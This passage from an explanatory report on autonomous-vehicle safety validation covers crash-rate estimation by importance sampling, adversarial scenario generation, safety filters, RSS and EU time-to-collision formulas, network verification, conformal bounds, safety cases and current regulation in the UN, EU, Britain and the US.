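To make crashes possible, the traffic model gives each simulated driver a small chance of temporarily overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembled police records. Simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. The close match shows that the calibration worked, but it is weaker evidence of how people would behave around an automated car, which may brake or hesitate in unfamiliar ways. The researchers also gave Autoware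 the true positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors.

### Events that the traffic model cannot produce

Importance sampling corrects for drawing scenarios from q instead of p, but it doesn't correct for errors in p itself. As the tester runs more drives, the estimate converges to the crash rate under p, even if real traffic differs from p. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in twice as often as under p, the true crash probability is two in a million, but the test will still give one in a million.

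A tester can check this kind of error without running more simulations. Doubling the assumed frequency of cut-ins doubles the weight of each crash, so the same simulated drives yield a new estimate. Reweighting cannot help with events that never occur in the simulation. If the traffic model leaves out flooded roads and school buses, which were involved in Waymo's recalls, even an extremely precise estimate will omit the crashes they might cause.

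Traffic models learned from recordings may also leave out rare events. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) gives the example of a prediction model that keeps only the six most likely outcomes, so dangerous ones are underrepresented. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering a diffusion model towards failures is a form of importance sampling, and that it makes failures more common if they score higher than safe outcomes. The proof starts from a learned model that approximates reality, and the search can find only failures that the model can generate.

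World models generate camera video as well as traffic. In principle, they could supply strange objects and weather that a conventional simulator lacks. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that such models produced realistic images but often unrealistic behaviour and physics. These errors became more common in longer simulations, and the researchers considered the models suitable only for short scenarios. In 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues saw promise in newer world models but still described realistic human behaviour over long periods as a major challenge. Estimating a crash rate also requires knowing how probable each generated event is on real roads, which convincing video does not provide.

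Crashes are hard to simulate realistically. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that in many generated crashes, the other driver keeps driving aggressively and never makes an emergency response. Its method, CrashSim, is guided by real crashes and represents each one as a sequence of intention, awareness of risk, emergency response and outcome. Braking at the last moment may turn a severe impact into a minor one, so leaving out the emergency response can distort estimates of severity as well as frequency.

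### Crashes that no policy could prevent

An optimiser rewarded for causing crashes may find ones that the car could not have avoided. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing tended to produce such unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures.

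Researchers have tried several ways to filter out unavoidable crashes. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car has at least 5 metres of space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than:

d = v² / (2a) + 1.5

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.8 metres. The rule is easy to apply, but it favours the scenario generator by counting too many crashes as avoidable. It leaves out reaction time, and half a second at that speed would add 7.5 metres. Taken literally, it also counts a crash as avoidable if a child steps out 5 metres ahead, because the road was clear an instant earlier. *Teach-to-Crash* therefore treats the result as only weak evidence that the driving system has a correctable fault.

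Liu, Wang and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake and leave out cases that need harder braking than any human driver used in recorded cut-ins. *FREA* (2024) builds the filter into the search by estimating the car's feasible states and limiting the other vehicles so that a safe response remains possible. This produced more near misses and far fewer unavoidable collisions. According to *SaFeR* (2026), however, an overly cautious limit makes the scenarios too easy.

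The result of any such filter depends on when the test starts. If it starts when the child appears, as in Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash, it does not assess whether the car was already going too fast.

Filtering out unavoidable crashes makes sense when the aim is to find faults that engineers can fix. A crash rate has to include them, because human crash statistics do. Removing them only from the policy's record would make the policy look safer than it is.

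### Training on generated danger

Developers also train policies on generated scenarios, and unavoidable crashes are a problem there too. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) notes that an unrestricted adversary tends to create situations with no solution, which makes it harder for the policy to improve. If every action ends in a crash, the policy cannot learn which action was better.

Whether a test shows that such training helps in unseen dangers depends on where its scenarios come from. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tested its policies on 100 unmodified Waymo scenes and on 100 collision scenes made by the generator used for training. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained on eight routes for each of eight types of scenario and tested on two other routes of the same types. Both papers report improvements, but the policies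 were tested only in ordinary traffic or on kinds of danger already used in training.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested policies on scenarios from several generators. Policies tended to have their lowest collision rates on scenarios from the generator they had trained with. The policy trained with CAT, for instance, had the fewest collisions in CAT's scenarios. But the policy trained with SAGE, the paper's own method, had almost as few there and completed more of its route than any other policy in every adversarial test. SAGE varies how aggressive the other vehicles are during training, which may explain why the benefit carried over to other generators' scenarios.

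Some of what a policy learns from one generator's dangerous scenarios therefore transfers to other generators, though less reliably than to new scenarios from the same one. These generators all mainly change how vehicles move, so even a test across several of them gives little evidence of how a policy would handle a blocked road or an animal. A harder test would be to train a policy on generated traffic and then run it on Fail2Drive's hand-built scenarios.

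## Safety guarantees, safety cases and official approval

Searching for failures produces examples and estimates, whereas certifying a driving policy means claiming that it has property B in every situation that meets condition A, perhaps with a stated probability. For example, B might be that the car never runs into the vehicle ahead, and A might include a limit on how hard that vehicle can brake. Researchers can prove many such claims, but they may not apply in an unseen environment, because nobody has checked whether A holds there.

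### A learned check on every action

A filter that vetoes unsafe actions, like the one MoViL applies at each step, can in theory guarantee safety by induction. If the car starts in a feasible state and every action takes it to another feasible state, it never commits a violation. This guarantee requires an accurate set of feasible states and a safe substitute whenever the filter rejects the policy's chosen action.

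Wang and Zhang approximate the first and do not certify the second. After a rejection, the car takes the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action would fail the same check. The candidates are random variations on the rejected action, so a hard swerve may not be among them. The predicted cost also discounts later violations by a factor of 0.95 per step, so at ten steps a second, a violation two seconds away has only 36% of the weight of an immediate one.

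In the toy problem of a car circling an obstacle, the trained network still classified 0.42% of unsafe states as safe. Suppose a filter has the same error rate for actions, and a policy proposes one fatal action per minute. If the errors were independent, the filter would let one through about every four hours. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a car that passes the same junction every day will meet the same error every day. The 0.42% figure is also only for the network that classifies states, and Wang and Zhang give no such figure for the two networks that check actions.

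Besides deterministic transitions, their recovery theorem requires:

ε₊ < p_min ≤ α − ε₋

Here p_min is the threshold for keeping a state (10% in the experiments), and α is the smallest share of the recorded drivers' actions that kept the car safe in any state the method should recover. The network may overestimate the probability of a safe next step by at most ε₊ and underestimate it by at most ε₋. With a 10% threshold and underestimates of up to 5 percentage points, safe actions must make up at least 15% of the recorded actions in each state the method should recover.

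Nobody knows the value of ε₊ on an unfamiliar road. The filter was trained on the same recordings as the policy, so an event that causes errors in one may well cause errors in the other. More recordings of the same kind would probably not help. On three benchmark tasks, a filter trained on a quarter of the data worked about as well as one trained on all of it.

### A formula for safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoids learning altogether. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It turns rules such as "do not hit the car in front" into formulas that a program can enforce on any policy, learned or not. For two cars in one lane, the minimum gap is:

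d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the front car brakes at b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² for a response time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s². It covers 10.25 metres before braking, reaching 21 m/s, and another 55.1 metres while stopping. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 40.4 metres, or about two seconds at the initial speed.

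If the assumed values are correct, the rear car cannot hit the front one. But if the rear car has worn tyres on a wet road and can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the front car at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) with the same gap. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the rear car's braking is false. The front car might also stop faster than b_max by hitting something. The required gap to a stationary object is 65.4 metres, so the sensors must detect it from at least that far away. A distance formula cannot protect a car that fails to detect an obstacle, as SimLingo failed to detect the painted wall.

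European law contains a simpler formula of this type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, requires a car to avoid a vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is at least:

TTC = v_rel / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

The car is closing at speed v_rel and can brake at β = 6 m/s². It takes ρ = 0.1 s to react, and its brakes take τ = 0.3 s to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 s. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 s before it cut in.

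The regulation also requires the car to meet these values in all environmental conditions. On snow, where a car might brake at only 3 m/s², it would need about 3.0 seconds to avoid the same collision by braking. The manufacturer would then have to find another way to avoid the collision, or keep the car off snow.

### Proofs about the network itself

Network verification proves that a neural network's output stays within bounds for every input in a stated range. Take an invented network with one hidden unit, which receives the gap g to the car ahead and the closing speed v:

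h = max(0, v − 0.4g), brake = 0.5h

If g is between 18 and 22 metres and v is between 9 and 11 m/s, the smallest possible value of v − 0.4g is 9 − 8.8 = 0.2, so the brake output is always at least 0.1. This calculation covers all of the infinitely many combinations of g and v in those ranges, which no number of test drives could do.

Larger networks are much harder to verify. Each hidden unit of this type can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They still checked networks of 300 units that advise aircraft how to avoid each other, proving some safety properties and finding inputs that violated others.

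Those aircraft networks have five inputs, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write down the range of situations that matters. A network that reads camera images has millions of inputs. For such networks, verifiers usually prove that the output barely changes if every pixel of a known image changes by a small amount. The proof doesn't cover a crocodile in the road, which changes thousands of pixels by a large amount. An engineer can't write down that situation either, because nobody has a formula for all the images that contain a crocodile.

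Proving a property of one output also does not prove that a whole drive is safe. For example, a policy proven to brake by at least 0.1 may still not stop in time. Proving that it will requires models of the car and of the other road users, and a new environment can make either model wrong.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction gives a statistical guarantee without any assumption about how the network works. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) used it in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* to put margins around forecasts of where other people will move. In outline, a developer would proceed as follows:

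1. Run the forecasting network on n recorded drives that it did not train on, and note its largest error in each.
2. Sort the errors and choose a permitted failure rate α.
3. Take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin.
4. Make the car keep at least that far from every forecast position.

With 99 drives and α = 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that is 1.2 metres, the largest error on a new drive will be at most 1.2 metres with a probability of at least 95%.

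The proof requires exchangeability, which means the new drive must be as likely as any of the 99 to have any given rank in the sorted list. Driving in a new town can break this assumption. Suppose a fifth of the drives there involve children running in ways that always exceed the margin, while the rest resemble the old ones. The guaranteed 95% then falls to 76%, and this drop cannot be detected from the calibration data. The car's own driving can also break the assumption, because pedestrians may move differently around a car that keeps further away.

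Even in familiar conditions, the 95% is an average over all drives, so nearly all the failures may happen at night. Small values of α also require a lot of data. For a failure rate of one in a million drives, the method needs at least 999,999 calibration drives, so the mileage problem applies here too.

### Safety cases and the operating domain

No regulator relies on any one of these guarantees. Developers instead assemble a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, called the operational design domain. For a shuttle between a station and a hospital, this domain might be one route in daylight with no snow.

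The main claim in the shuttle's safety case might be that the shuttle does not expose people on the route to unreasonable risk. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the shuttle detects pedestrians early enough, stops within a certain distance and recognises when snow begins. Each needs evidence, such as track tests, a crash rate estimated by importance sampling, or a proof like that of RSS. The guarantees above can serve as evidence, provided that their assumptions become claims with evidence of their own. If a proof relies on the shuttle braking at 4 m/s², the developer has to show that the road always allows it.

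ISO 21448 (2022) covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera that does not detect a pig. Hazards from a camera that fails come under another standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing uncovers unknown hazards, which the developer then reduces by redesigning the system or narrowing its operating domain. Finally, the developer must argue that the remaining unknown hazards pose an acceptably low risk, which is the hardest part to support with evidence.

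UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets requirements for the safety case. It lists many topics that a developer must address or justify omitting, and it requires independent assessment and continued monitoring. It does not prescribe specific tests or set a pass mark for driving. This flexibility suits new technology but relies heavily on the assessor, because a developer who both writes the argument and chooses the evidence may overlook what contradicts it.

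Restricting a car to a narrow domain is the most practical defence against distribution shift, because it limits the conditions the car has to handle. Under the EU regulation, the car must recognise conditions such as rain, fog, light and type of road, anticipate leaving its domain and then stop safely. But a domain only specifies conditions, and many unseen events can happen within them, such as a wall appearing across a dry street at noon.

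The regulation partly addresses situations missing from recorded data. Its list of objects to consider includes animals, debris and shopping carts. It also states that critical scenarios should not be limited to values already found in databases. A policy that does not react to pigs because its recordings had none would be hard to defend under these rules.

### What the law requires

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | Main evidence | Standard of safety | Binding limit on crash rate |
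|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Approved in June 2026, due to take effect in early 2027 | Safety case, audit, tests, monitoring | No unreasonable risk, and at least a competent and careful driver | None |
| European Union | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 | Safety concept, audit, scenario tests, monitoring | No more risk than comparable manual driving | None, but an indicative figure |
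| Great Britain | Act passed in 2024, full implementation planned for 2027 | Evidence that the car can drive safely and legally | At least careful and competent drivers | None in the Act |
| US federal law | No dedicated regulation | Manufacturer's own certification to general vehicle standards | No unreasonable risk | None |

The UN's vehicle forum approved two near-identical sets of rules in June 2026, one for each of two treaties. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a car approved in one country under the 1958 treaty can be sold in the others without further checks, but the 1998 treaty, which covers the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition.

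The 1958 version is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that was too early for this version.

Under the draft ADS regulations, manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, submit a safety case and report on how the cars perform after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft does include general duties, such as a requirement that the system's driving must not cause a collision. A session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs'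 *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* confirms that the drafters chose to rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass marks.

That choice makes sense for a technology that faces so many possible situations, because a developer could train a policy to pass any fixed list of tests. But it makes the outcome depend on how well each authority assesses a safety case. In working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs in autumn 2026, Britain also identified requirements with no matching rule for assessing them. Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands suggested regulating how companies manage AI, partly to avoid reapproving every model update. Waymo's school-bus fault,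 which was introduced by a routine update, is a reason for caution about dropping those approvals.

The EU regulation is more specific and covers automated parking and vehicles on predefined routes or in predefined areas. For example, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a visible pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. Authorities check the manufacturer's documents through "targeted spot checks and tests", and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety.

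The only crash rate in the EU rules is in a footnote, which suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. At an average of 25 mph, this rate equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the US average in 2025. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets it would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. That is nearly three times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

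Until this year, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type per year in the EU. Driving 12 hours a day, 1,500 vehicles would need about four and a half years to reach 30 million hours. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the cap, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. Cars using it must avoid every collision with anything in their path, and the approval authority sets the pass marks. This is realistic because a slow car can nearly always stop in time.

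Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles. These must aim to make automated cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on how to write the principles and said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no federal approval of driving policies. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards for equipment such as brakes and lights, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. In January 2026, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the UN draft, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own law. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would widen NHTSA's powers and replace differing state rules.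 NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include a chapter on safety cases, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

### How safe is safe enough?

The argument for accepting cars that are merely safer than the average driver is that more people would die during the wait for better ones. In most of the scenarios that Kalra and Groves modelled for RAND in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), introducing cars 10% safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. This standard is also the easiest to measure, because crash statistics already exist. But a lower average can hide a shift in who gets hurt. If deaths among car occupants fell by 100 and deaths among pedestrians rose by 50, the average would improve, but pedestrians could reasonably object.

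The careful and competent driver is a stricter standard, and it can be applied to a single event. The law already expects this of every human driver. If a car ignored a school bus and hit a child, the parents would not be satisfied to learn that drunk drivers do worse. Engineers can also use the standard before a fleet has driven millions of miles, by asking what a careful and competent driver would do in each scenario.

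The careful-driver standard is hard to define precisely. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft UN guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, with either a reference-driver model or a description of good behaviour, and no approach is presumed better. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard with different models.

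The "no unreasonable risk" standard covers dangers that no individual driver poses, such as a software fault that stops a whole fleet on the same evening. It also lets a regulator consider what precautions were available. But it is vague, and the manufacturer usually proposes what counts as reasonable. The EU regulation makes it less vague by defining unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations, which brings it close to the first standard.

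The standards work better together than alone. Crash statistics can measure average safety after release, while judgements about careful driving can reveal a dangerous habit that the average hides. The UN rules and the British Act both combine two standards.

A benchmark's cost limit does not correspond to any of them. Researchers choose limits such as 10 to compare methods, without considering human crash rates. A policy that matched the human crash rate in the IIHS study would have about 0.0000008 crashes per 300-metre drive, whereas a limit of 10 allows a second of collision on every drive.

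The EU's rule for automated parking is the closest legal counterpart to a safety cost limit of zero. It applies only at speeds up to 30 km/h, in a place the manufacturer has described in advance.
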